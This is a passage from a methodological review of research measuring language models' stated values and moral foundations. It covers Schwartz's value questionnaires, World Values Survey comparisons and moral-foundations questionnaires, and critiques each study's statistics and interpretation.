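The chatbots' answers fit Schwartz's circle of values less well than the paper suggests. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues point to correlations that match his theory, such as .62 between the neighbours conformity and tradition and −.59 between security and self-direction, but their table also contains several that don't. Two other pairs of neighbours correlated negatively, self-direction and stimulation at −.47 and achievement and power at −.07. The 40 runs also come from only four chatbots, so a few differences among them can produce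 almost any pattern.

As a further check, the four chatbots were given two dilemmas from mental health care, one setting universalism against power and the other self-direction against tradition. They chose universalism and self-direction in all 80 answers. This agrees with their questionnaire scores, but because all four chose alike, it can't show that differences in scores predict differences in choices.

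### Newer models

Segerer (2025) compared Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1, and reported results for the four regions of the circle rather than the ten values. Self-transcendence was clearly rated highest. In Segerer's statistical model, the odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as large for a self-transcendence item as for an openness item, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 6.7. For ChatGPT and Gemini, ratings of the other three regions were too close to rank with confidence.

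DeepSeek differed from the other two mainly on self-enhancement (achievement and power). Its odds of a higher rating there were lower by a further factor of about eight, but the interval is very wide, from a reduction of about 9% to more than 99%. Segerer had predicted the lower self-enhancement ratings from the collectivist values of Chinese culture. He had also predicted that DeepSeek would rate self-transcendence higher than the Western models do, but found no evidence for that. With only one Chinese model in the comparison, the difference could reflect either culture or one developer's decision about how its chatbot should talk about itself. DeepSeek's explanations, in which it denied having personal ambitions, fit the second account at least as well.

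Huang and colleagues ran a better test of the cultural explanation, using five American models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick) and five Chinese ones (Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, Seed 1.6 and GLM-4.5). Each model answered the PVQ-40 ten times with each of the five versions of the instructions, and the items were in a new random order every time.

The models consistently put self-direction, universalism and benevolence at the top and power, achievement and tradition at the bottom. For most of them, conformity, security, hedonism and stimulation lay in between. Any two models' scores correlated above .85 unless one was Gemini, whose average correlation with the others was .70. Gemini is American, and the Chinese models didn't form a group of their own. A Chinese translation of the questionnaire gave almost the same profiles as the English one, with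 correlations of at least .95 for every model. These results make a general difference between Chinese and American models unlikely, though they don't directly refute Segerer, who tested DeepSeek R1 and not V3. The newest of these models date from the summer of 2025, and most developers have since replaced them.

### What recurs across the studies

The table leaves out Fischer and colleagues because their word counts aren't ratings.

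| Study | Models | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotto and colleagues, separate prompts | GPT-3 | benevolence, universalism, security | conformity, tradition, stimulation |
| Miotto and colleagues, with earlier answers | GPT-3 | self-direction, universalism, benevolence | conformity, security, tradition |
| Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (relative to people) | Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | universalism; self-direction in three of four | achievement, power, face; mostly security |
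| Segerer (regions of the circle) | Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o, DeepSeek R1 | self-transcendence | self-enhancement, clearly so only for DeepSeek |
| Huang and colleagues | ten models from 2024 and 2025 | self-direction, universalism, benevolence | power, achievement, tradition |

Universalism is high in every row. Benevolence is nearly as consistent, though the 2023 chatbots differed on it, and self-direction is slightly less so. Power is low in most studies, and later work on ten models confirms this part of the early results. The exception is GPT-3 with separate prompts, where power ranked sixth with a score of 5.34.

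Results for the other values vary much more. Security ranked third or ninth for GPT-3, depending on the procedure. It was below the human level for most of the 2023 chatbots and in the middle for the models of 2024 and 2025. Achievement was in the middle for GPT-3 and near the bottom for the newer models. Stimulation has ranked as high as fourth and as low as eighth. The studies used different questionnaires and instructions as well as different models, so we can't tell how much of this variation comes from changes in the models.

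### Do models share human priorities?

Huang and colleagues also gave the PVQ-40 to Americans recruited online and kept the 47 who passed the attention checks. These participants' average scores correlated with the models' average scores at .91. Huang and colleagues conclude that models reproduce the human order of values. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, who tested older models, conclude that chatbots diverge substantially from people.

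The two conclusions can both be true, because a model can rank values in roughly the same order as people do but exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose that people's centred scores are 0.5 for universalism and −1 for power, and that a model doubles every human score, giving 1 and −2 for these two values. The correlation between the model and people is exactly 1, because doubling every score doesn't affect it. But testing each value separately would show the model above the human level on universalism and below it on power, as in the 2023 results.

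Even for the order of the values, a correlation of .91 is weaker evidence than it seems. It is a Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks and gives the most weight to values far from the average. Suppose people's centred scores for ten values are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.8, and a model gives the same scores except that it reverses the middle four. The Pearson correlation is still about .94 and the Spearman correlation is .88, although both are −1 over the middle four alone. A correlation of .91 is therefore good evidence that models and people agree about which values belong at the two ends, but almost no evidence about whether they agree on security, conformity, hedonism and stimulation. Researchers could check this by also reporting the correlation without the extreme values.

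The averages of those 47 Americans correlated at only .79 with published averages from a much larger international study, so the models matched this small American sample better than the sample matched people worldwide. The participants also differed widely from one another. Correlations between pairs of them ranged from −.79, or nearly opposite priorities, to .98, so a model that resembles the average resembles some people closely and others hardly at all.

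Models' high ratings make the middle of the ranking more fragile still. Huang and colleagues found that models gave higher scores than people did, and GPT-3 is an extreme example of what can follow. With separate prompts and a temperature of 0.1, it scored 6.00 on six of the ten values, so power tied for first place with benevolence. At temperature 1, benevolence had slipped to 5.82, while power was down to 4.57 and in ninth place. A score of 6 can only go down when the answers become more random, and it goes down furthest where the model was least sure of its answer. The ranking at high temperature thus depended partly on how certain GPT-3 was about each item, which the ranking at low temperature had concealed. (The single run at temperature 0 differs again, with only benevolence and security at 6.00, which is odd because the most probable answers should have dominated at 0.1 too.)

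Newer models also give values similar scores, as Qwen3-30B did with its five values tied at 6.00, so one or two answers can decide the order. The gap between universalism and power in most recent results is much larger, and a few changed answers would not reverse their order. A published ranking alone is not enough to support a claim that a model ranks security above conformity, or hedonism above stimulation.

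## Can World Values Survey items yield a value ranking?

The World Values Survey (WVS) is a cross-national survey of beliefs and attitudes that researchers have carried out in seven waves since 1981. The latest wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries and territories with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The survey is attractive for research on language models because every question comes with answers from people around the world. But most of the questions don't ask how important a value is.

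One World Values Survey question asks whether employers should favour people of their own country over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Another asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, a bad thing or neither. Both record attitudes, so the answers may reflect current events, such as high unemployment, as well as values. A few questions come closer to values, such as one about how important friends are to the respondent, but they don't cover Schwartz's circle. Researchers therefore have to derive a measure from the answers. Some calculate how similar a model's answers are to those of each country, and some place the model on a map of cultures. Others convert the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values, which is the only one of these methods that produces a value ranking.

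### Similarity to countries

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled 2,556 multiple-choice questions under the name GlobalOpinionQA. They took 353 from the WVS and the rest from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. They tested one chatbot, which their employer Anthropic had trained with human feedback and a set of written principles. For each question q, they compared the probabilities P that the model gave to the possible answers with the shares C of a country's respondents who chose them. The similarity over n questions is

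S = (1/n) Σ [1 − JS(P_q, C_q)],

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute it, one averages the two distributions, measures how far each lies from that average, and takes the square root of the mean of the two results. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no answer in common.

One question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the model's answer has a similarity of about 0.55 with the United States' and 0.22 with Russia's. Over all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Even when the questions were in Russian, its answers were not most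 similar to Russia's.

The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the answers. Suppose a model always answers "agree strongly" on a five-point scale, everyone in one country answers "agree" and everyone in another answers "disagree strongly". Both countries get a similarity of 0. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps the answers would have to move along the scale to match. With this distance, the first country gets a similarity of 0.75 and the second still gets 0.

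Liu and his co-authors put 144 WVS questions to models as recent as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and the results largely confirm the earlier pattern. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for closeness to the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Although a Chinese company developed it, it wasn't especially close to China. Unlike in the earlier findings, asking in a language of the country brought the models closer to its people in more than 82% of 240 comparisons.

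They asked each model to state a percentage for every answer instead of choosing one. A model may treat this as a request to estimate how people answer, in which case a high score shows that it knows public opinion, not that it shares it. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, directly asked Gemma and OpenAI models to imagine how random people would respond to a topic. They also computed the share of each country's population in favour of each topic. Most correlations between the countries they studied were between 0.7 and 0.95, so a model that resembles one of these countries will resemble most of the others too.

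Similarity scores rank countries by how closely their answers match a model's, but they don't rank the model's values. Two models could have the same score for Sweden, one because its answers on religion match those of Swedes and the other because its answers on immigration do.

### A position on the cultural map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the differences between societies on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values such as tolerance and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The map uses ten survey questions and principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. *Measurement Validity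 in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives the formulas that convert these two sums into the published coordinates:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put the ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and measured the straight-line distance from each model to 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o landed 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models were on the self-expression side. They differed more on the other axis, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more secular and GPT-4-turbo more traditional, with no trend over time. (Telling a model to answer as somebody from a particular country brought it closer to most countries, but not to all.)

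The prompt described the model as "an average human being" or used a similar phrase, such as "world citizen". A model that took this literally would try to estimate the average person's answers, which would not place it near Finland on the map. We can't tell whether GPT-4o's position reflects its own attitudes or a poor estimate of the average person's.

Two coordinates also can't determine how a model ranks ten values. Less deference to authority and greater acceptance of abortion both move a model towards the secular end, so models with different answers can have the same coordinates. The axes depend on which countries the researcher includes. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* applied a stricter rule about missing data than Tao and colleagues and kept only 88 countries.

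### Converting attitudes into Schwartz's values

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a value ranking from the WVS. They tested 106 models, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and compared them with about 95,000 respondents from the survey's latest wave. Converting the survey answers into a ranking takes five steps.

1. Five language models, among them GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, decided by majority vote which of Schwartz's ten values each of 242 WVS questions concerns.
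2. The researchers put the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1. For the question about friends, "very important" counts as 1, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0.
3. Each of the 106 models answered all the questions in 625 scenarios. The scenarios combine four kinds of circumstance (economics, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy) at five levels each. This makes 242 × 625, or about 150,000, queries per model.
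4. For every question, the researchers weighted the answer scores by the model's probabilities. A model that gives "very important" 70% and "rather important" 30% scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.66, or about 0.90, on the friends question.
5. They combined the scores of the questions that concern each value. The result is a list of ten numbers, one per value, for each model in each scenario.

The paper describes the last step in two ways. The formula in its main text is

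v = Σ_q w_q ⊙ Σ_a P(a | q) φ(a),

where P(a | q) is the probability of answer a to question q, φ(a) is the answer's score on the ten values, and ⊙ means multiplying value by value. The weight w_q is +1 for a value that the question supports, −1 for one that it opposes and 0 for the rest. Welcoming greater respect for authority could then raise a model's conformity score and lower its self-direction score. The appendix, however, describes the scores of human respondents as plain averages, without minus signs or centring. If a question belongs to two values, the same answer then raises or lowers both. The published scores, such as 0.85 for stimulation in one human group, look more like averages than sums over many questions. If Zhang and colleagues scored people by one method and models by the other, the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.

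### Are models outside the human range?

Zhang and colleagues represent each model's results and each country's respondents as clouds of points in ten dimensions. They measure the distance between two clouds with a formula that adds the squared distance between their centres to a term for differences in their spread. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484. Most models were further than that from their nearest country, and differences between the centres accounted for about 92% of the squared distance. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less than the least varied country. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "value crystallization" and suggest that training compresses human values into a narrow, idealised core.

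One exception is the Chinese model Hunyuan-7B, which was 0.410 from the average of all human respondents, closer than the typical human distance of 0.527. Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest away, at 1.505.

The small spread is weak evidence of crystallization, because a country's cloud consists of many people who each answered once, while a model's consists of one model in 625 scenarios. Step 4 also averages over a model's possible answers before the comparison, which removes some of the variation that remains in a person's single answer. The distance between the centres is more informative, but people answered without any scenario, and scenarios affect the scores. For example, those about social norms significantly changed the scores for eight of the ten values. Comparing people only with the models' answers in a neutral setting would be fairer.

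### Testing the conversion on people

We can check the conversion without using any model's answers, because Schwartz and Bardi have already established how people usually rank these values. In the paper's table of results, the top three values for respondents worldwide are universalism, power and conformity. The methods section defines these columns as the values with the highest mean scores, not the values on which a group differs most from others. The conversion therefore ranks power second among the ten values for people in general, whereas Schwartz and Bardi found it ranked last. They found benevolence ranked first, but it is missing from the conversion's top three.

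This is probably due to the questions assigned to power rather than a difference in samples, since Schwartz and Bardi found a similar order across societies. Schwartz defines power as a person's own desire for status and control, and these questions probably measure something else. For example, if the five models assigned the question about respect for authority to power, everyone who would welcome more respect for authority would get a higher power score, including people who don't want to be in charge of anyone. Zhang and colleagues have released their processed questionnaire, so other researchers can check which questions raised the score.

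In the one assignment that the paper describes in detail, all five models assigned the question about friends to both stimulation and conformity. The paper reports no votes for benevolence, the obvious choice. Zhang and colleagues treat unanimity as a sign of high confidence, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. Human experts on Schwartz's theory would be a better check than a fifth model.

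Even with better assignments, the ranking would have a problem because WVS questions vary in how easy they are to agree with. PVQ respondents answer the same question about every portrait, so their ratings of different values are roughly comparable. Suppose the WVS questions for one value concern friends and family, which nearly everyone calls important, and those for another concern divisive political issues. The first value will score higher even among people who care more about the second.

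The five types of people that Zhang and colleagues identify raise further doubts. They describe the largest, with 37.1% of respondents, as high in stimulation and self-direction, but its top values in the table are power, universalism and conformity. They describe another, the "Driven Achiever", as high in power and self-direction, but its top values in the table are universalism, tradition and conformity. Perhaps the descriptions compare each type with the others and the table ranks values within a type, but then the same group has two quite different profiles. A third type, about a quarter of respondents, scores low on all ten values. Because the theory concerns the relative importance of values, uniformly low scores reveal little about anyone's priorities. The human scores aren't centred, so this group may just contain people who tend to answer at the low end of the scales.

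The conversion also ranks models' values in an unusual order. Stimulation ranks first for nine of the 12 closed models in the table, and benevolence reaches the top three only for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Huang and colleagues' PVQ-40 results, benevolence was near the top and achievement near the bottom. Both studies tested GPT-4o, but its top three values in Zhang and colleagues' results are stimulation, universalism and achievement. The PVQ result is the more credible account of GPT-4o's stated priorities because the conversion fails to recover the human order.

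This criticism applies less to the distances between models and people. If Zhang and colleagues scored both the same way, a large distance still means that a model answered the survey differently from people, whatever we call the ten dimensions. But the study doesn't establish that models value stimulation most, or that they resemble a human type drawn to power.

Researchers could test the conversion on the European Social Survey, which includes both the 21-item PVQ and questions about attitudes. They could convert respondents' attitude answers into value scores and compare the resulting ranking with the one from the same respondents' PVQ answers. If the two rankings disagree, there is no reason to trust the conversion for models.

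### Agreement with social groups

Wightman and colleagues used that survey for a different purpose, to find out which people in Europe agree most with current models. They compared ten models with 50,116 individuals in 29 European countries and Israel. For a question with R possible answers, the agreement between a person's answer a_p and a model's answer a_m is

A = 1 − |a_p − a_m| / R,

which they averaged over the questions and then over the members of a group.

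This score favours models that choose the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always answers 3 averages 0.76, while one that always answers 5 averages 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745) and Mistral Large (0.708) had the highest overall agreement, and both tended to choose midpoints. Their lead over GPT-5.5 (0.581) is therefore poor evidence that they share more of Europeans' views. Wightman and colleagues checked how a model that always chose the midpoint would score, and concluded that extreme answering doesn't explain their main findings about groups.

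Agreement was higher with people who were richer, better educated or less religious. Average agreement differed by 0.0385 between the people most and least comfortable with their household income, by 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims, and by 0.0896 between Sweden and Bulgaria. On a five-point scale, even the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is less than half a step per question. Weighting the respondents so that every country had the same social composition hardly changed the differences between countries.

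Depending on the model, country and 15 social characteristics together explained 28% to 43% of the variation in individual agreement, and country alone explained 7% to 28%. When Wightman and colleagues used only the PVQ items, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, but not for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the broader questions partly capture a country's political climate and media. That fits the distinction between attitudes and values, and suggests that a model's closeness to a country on WVS questions may reflect current politics more than shared priorities.

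### Can the survey compare countries at all?

Comparing countries on a value requires questions that work the same way in each country, a property survey researchers call measurement invariance. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every country, and metric invariance means that each question is as closely related to the underlying value in one country as in another. Comparing averages also requires that people who hold a value equally strongly tend to give the same answers wherever they live. If "respect for authority" makes people in one country think of their parents and people in another think of the army, equal agreement doesn't show that they hold the value equally strongly.

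According to Wightman and colleagues' review, Alemán and Woods (2016) found that the WVS value orientations lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) obtained better results for the short PVQ in the European Social Survey. The lack of invariance in the WVS orientations makes GPT-4o's distance of 4.10 from Jordan harder to interpret than its distance of 0.20 from Finland. GPT-4o clearly answers the ten questions differently from Jordanians, but to call this a difference in values, researchers would have to show that the questions measure the same thing in Jordan, in Finland and in a language model.

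## What do models answer on moral-foundations questionnaires?

Much of the research on models' moral judgements, as opposed to their values, relies on moral foundations theory. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 to explain why similar moral themes recur in very different cultures. They argued that people judge many acts quickly and intuitively, using several innate systems, or foundations, that each culture then shapes. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the problem that each foundation supposedly solved for our ancestors: care protected children, fairness helped people benefit from cooperation, loyalty held groups together, authority helped people get along in hierarchies, and purity (or sanctity) helped them avoid disease. Haidt later proposed liberty as a sixth foundation.

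In the United States, liberals tend to give care and fairness much more weight than loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives weigh all five about equally. Psychologists call the first two the individualizing foundations and the other three the binding foundations.

### The MFQ-30 and the MFQ-2

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30) has 30 scored items in two parts. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding what is right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second, they rate how much they agree with statements, also from 0 to 5.

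| Foundation | A consideration from the relevance part | A statement from the agreement part |
|---|---|---|
| Care | someone suffered emotionally | "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue" |
| Fairness | someone acted unfairly | "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" |
| Loyalty | someone betrayed their group | "I am proud of my country's history" |
| Authority | someone showed a lack of respect for authority | "Men and women each have different roles to play in society" |
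| Purity | someone did something disgusting | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" |

A foundation's score is the mean of six answers, three from each part. Two other items check attention and don't count towards any score. An attentive respondent should rate whether somebody was good at math as having little moral relevance, and should agree that it is better to do good than to do bad.

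Some of the statements, like the portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire, fit a chatbot poorly. For example, a model has no country, so it can't be proud of its country's history, and this may lower its loyalty score. The relevance items are less of a problem because they are about judging other people's acts.

The fairness items combine different ideas. One item is the statement that it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Someone who thinks people should get what they have earned may reject that statement and still object strongly to cheating. The 36-item revision of 2023, the MFQ-2, therefore splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions). A model's fairness score on the older questionnaire can't be compared directly with either of the new scores. *Cultural Bias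 in Large Language Models* (2025), which gave the MFQ-2 to models, wrongly lists its six foundations as the original five plus liberty.

### Why foundation scores cannot join a Schwartz ranking

Schwartz's questionnaires measure which goals matter to the respondent, while the MFQ mostly measures what the respondent thinks makes an act right or wrong. A ranking of the five foundation scores therefore differs from a stated value ranking, though the two look much alike. Schwartz's hedonism, stimulation and achievement values have no counterpart among the foundations. The authority foundation also differs from Schwartz's power value, because people who want children to learn respect for authority may not want authority themselves.

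The overall level of the answers also means something different here than it does for Schwartz's values. Suppose one model scores 5 on all five foundations and another scores 2 on all five. The first treats far more things as morally important, and moral psychologists would report that as a finding. Centring would remove the same difference from Schwartz scores. Researchers therefore have no common scale for ranking a care score of 4.2 against a benevolence score of 5.1, though they can test whether the two kinds of score correlate across respondents.

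### GPT-3 and PaLM in 2023

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-30 to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, all now obsolete. They put each item in its own prompt after a meaningless example, such as "The sky is blue" with the label "very relevant", and varied the label so that the example wouldn't favour one answer. For each item they kept the most frequent answer. The main text reports 50 repetitions, but the appendix reports six. With the temperature at 0 and only six possible labels, 50 repetitions would add little information beyond the first six.

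The models were compared with nine human groups: liberals, moderates and conservatives in each of three populations (anonymous internet users, American students and South Korean students). The distance between a model's scores m and a group's average scores h is the sum of the absolute differences over the five foundations, Σ|m − h|.

| Model | Nearest group | Distance | Second nearest group | Distance |
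|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | conservative Americans | 2.600 | conservative internet users | 3.230 |
| GPT-3 Curie | conservative Koreans | 3.500 | moderate Americans | 3.750 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | conservative internet users | 1.230 | moderate internet users | 1.483 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | moderate Koreans | 1.817 | liberal Koreans | 1.833 |
| PaLM | conservative Koreans | 0.900 | moderate Koreans | 0.933 |

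Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that most of the models resembled conservatives, and suggest that the training data may have had a slight conservative bias. The choice of nearest group is fragile, because changing one answer by one point moves a foundation score by about 0.17 points, which can change the difference between a model's distances to two groups by up to 0.33. For every model except Babbage, the difference between its distances to the two nearest groups is smaller than that.

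DaVinci2's distance from liberal internet users, 4.033, is too large for one answer to explain, but it doesn't show that the model had conservative morals. Suppose that liberals average 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 on the five foundations, and conservatives average 3 on each. A model that answers 3 to every item is then at distance 0 from the conservatives and 6 from the liberals. DaVinci2 weighted the foundations fairly evenly, so part of its apparent conservatism may have come from answers that depended too little on the content of the items. Instructing it to be politically conservative doubled its distance from conservative internet users, to 2.437. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism.

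To test consistency, the researchers placed 50 random dialogues from books before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, its care and authority scores changed more, and PaLM was steadier overall. The researchers describe the profiles as relatively stable. Irrelevant text did little to change the answers, but a model whose answers didn't depend on the items would also pass this test.

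Abdulhai and colleagues also asked DaVinci2 to donate to Save the Children, after prompts that were each chosen to raise its score on one foundation. It gave $88 on average after the care prompt and $145 after the loyalty prompt, which they take as evidence that MFQ scores are related to behaviour. But the loyalty prompt was "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", and talk of sacrifice could easily raise donations whatever its effect on the questionnaire score. A better test would compare models whose scores differ without such prompts. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) takes this approach with the moral advice that models give.

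### Later models on moral vignettes

Studies of newer models have not confirmed the conservative lean, although much of this work uses a different instrument, the Moral Foundations Vignettes. Each vignette describes in one sentence somebody violating one foundation, and respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is from 0 to 4. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 vignettes to 21 models, from GPT-3.5 to Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Compared with a representative American sample, the models on average rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong, with the largest difference for loyalty.

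Abdulhai and colleagues found that the large DaVinci2 gave answers closer to people's than the smaller versions of GPT-3 did. Kirgis instead found that, for almost every developer, more capable models were further from the human ratings. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback moved DaVinci3 away from people's answers, but in their own figures DaVinci3 was further than DaVinci2 from only three of the nine groups and closer to five. Kirgis also considers such training a possible cause of the differences he found, but his data can't establish this.

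Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave 90 vignettes to six models, including DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models rated fairness violations most harshly, at 2.86 on average, and loyalty violations most mildly, at 1.50. These averages depend partly on the vignettes. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, which few people would call extremely wrong. Comparing the models' ratings with human ratings of the same vignettes, as Kirgis did, is therefore more informative than ranking the foundations by their average ratings.

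### Six open models and 1,282 Norwegians

Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, used the questionnaire with its attention checks. They tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and two Norwegian-specialised models called NorMistral. These models are small, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial ones. The human reference sample is 1,282 Norwegians who answered in September 2021. This version numbers the answers from 1 to 6 and adds them up for each foundation, so each foundation score lies between 6 and 36.

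A model passed the attention check if it rated the math item 3 or lower and the item about doing good 4 or higher. Among the human respondents, 92.2% passed. Gemma 4 and the two Qwen3 models passed at least as often, while the other three passed far less often. When Andersen and Dichas reversed the numbering of the answers, Qwen3-8B's probability of passing fell from 99% to about 30%, so it had probably been responding to the digits more than to their meaning.

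The three models that failed the attention check had average scores close to the human averages on every foundation. Without the check, they would have seemed the most human-like models in the study, although their answers hardly depended on the items. The 2023 comparisons with political groups could be misleading for the same reason.

For the models that passed, Andersen and Dichas measured the distance from the average Norwegian as

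d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the model's five scores, μ the Norwegian averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the scores vary and go together across people. A deviation counts for less if Norwegians themselves often differ in that way. Averaged over the two answer orders, Gemma 4's profile had a d² of 3.65 and Qwen3-14B's 6.26. To interpret these figures, it helps to know that the average d² of the respondents themselves is almost exactly 5, the number of foundations. Gemma 4 was thus already closer to the average Norwegian than a typical Norwegian is.

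The researchers then tried to steer the models towards the Norwegian average, first with a persona prompt. It described an adult Norwegian who grew up in a welfare society and answers honestly. With it, d² fell to 2.05 for Gemma 4 and 2.37 for Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-8B, with only the normal answer order, it fell from 11.59 to 2.69. Andersen and Dichas stress that the prompt contained no information about how Norwegians had answered. But it did tell the model that it had a "moderate" moral outlook typical of Norwegians. Gemma 4 had scored about six points above the Norwegians on both care and fairness, so moderation alone would have brought it closer. A persona with moderate views and no nationality would show how much the models had used any knowledge of Norway. (*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far MFQ scores move under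 many different personas.)

Their other method, activation steering, changes the model's internal computations directly. They ran a model on two contrasting sentences, one about loyalty and one about betrayal, and subtracted the average activations at one layer for the betrayal sentence from those for the loyalty sentence. While the model answered the questionnaire, they added five times this difference to the activations at the same layer to push towards loyalty, or subtracted it to push towards betrayal. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 with the normal answer order.

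| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4, no steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Steered towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
| Steered towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |

Steering towards loyalty raised authority and purity scores at least as much as loyalty scores. Steering towards betrayal should have lowered Gemma 4's loyalty score but raised it slightly. It also moved the model's overall profile much closer to that of Norwegians, mainly because its very high care and fairness scores fell by about five points. A small d² is therefore poor evidence that a model shares a population's moral outlook.

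### Five foundations or two?

Among the Norwegians, the five foundations are hardly distinct. Loyalty and authority correlate at .67, but neither scale is very reliable, and unreliable measurement lowers a correlation. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' internal consistencies (here .71 and .68), which gives about .96. The corrected correlation is about .97 between care and fairness, .90 between purity and loyalty, and .93 between purity and authority. The Norwegian answers mostly show how people differ on two groups of foundations, the individualizing (care and fairness) and the binding (loyalty, authority and purity). Zangari and colleagues describe a Swedish study in which five factors fitted the answers better than two or three, though still not very well. That study also found further problems with versions in languages other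 than English.

How a model ranks loyalty, authority and purity is hard to interpret. The gap between the individualizing foundations (care and fairness) and the binding ones (loyalty, authority and purity) is easier to compare with people. Gemma 4 had the human pattern, but with a gap of about 11 points instead of five. Both Qwen3 models scored purity about as high as care and fairness. Purity is barely distinguishable from loyalty and authority in Norwegians' answers, so we can't assume that this high score means what it would mean in a person. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) adds to the uncertainty, because it found different profiles when models answered the MFQ in different languages.

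### Are the models hypocrites?

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) reports how GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered both the MFQ and the vignettes. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 didn't produce valid results. Both GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were reasonably consistent within each instrument, compared with people, but their MFQ answers conflicted with their judgements of the vignettes. Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy because they take the MFQ to measure the principles a respondent professes and the vignettes to measure how the respondent applies them. On this view, a respondent who gives loyalty a high score should also judge disloyal acts harshly.

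Hypocrisy normally means professing a principle and acting against it. A model that rates a vignette is answering another questionnaire, not acting. The mismatch is therefore between two kinds of self-report, and it can't show which of them, if either, matches the model's conduct.

The statistics are also a problem, because the "respondents" in the study by Nunes and colleagues were repeated runs of one model, not different people. Suppose a model scores loyalty at about 4 and judges disloyal acts harshly in every run, with a little random variation in both. The two sets of answers agree, but their correlation across runs is close to zero.

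It would be a real contradiction if a model rated loyalty as extremely relevant but judged disloyal acts much more mildly than people with the same loyalty score do. Even that might not be unique to models. Oliver and colleagues argue that we should expect the two instruments to give different results, because one measures abstract principles and the other measures judgements of particular situations. They cite research in which abstract thinking strengthened people's individualizing foundations and concrete thinking strengthened their binding ones.

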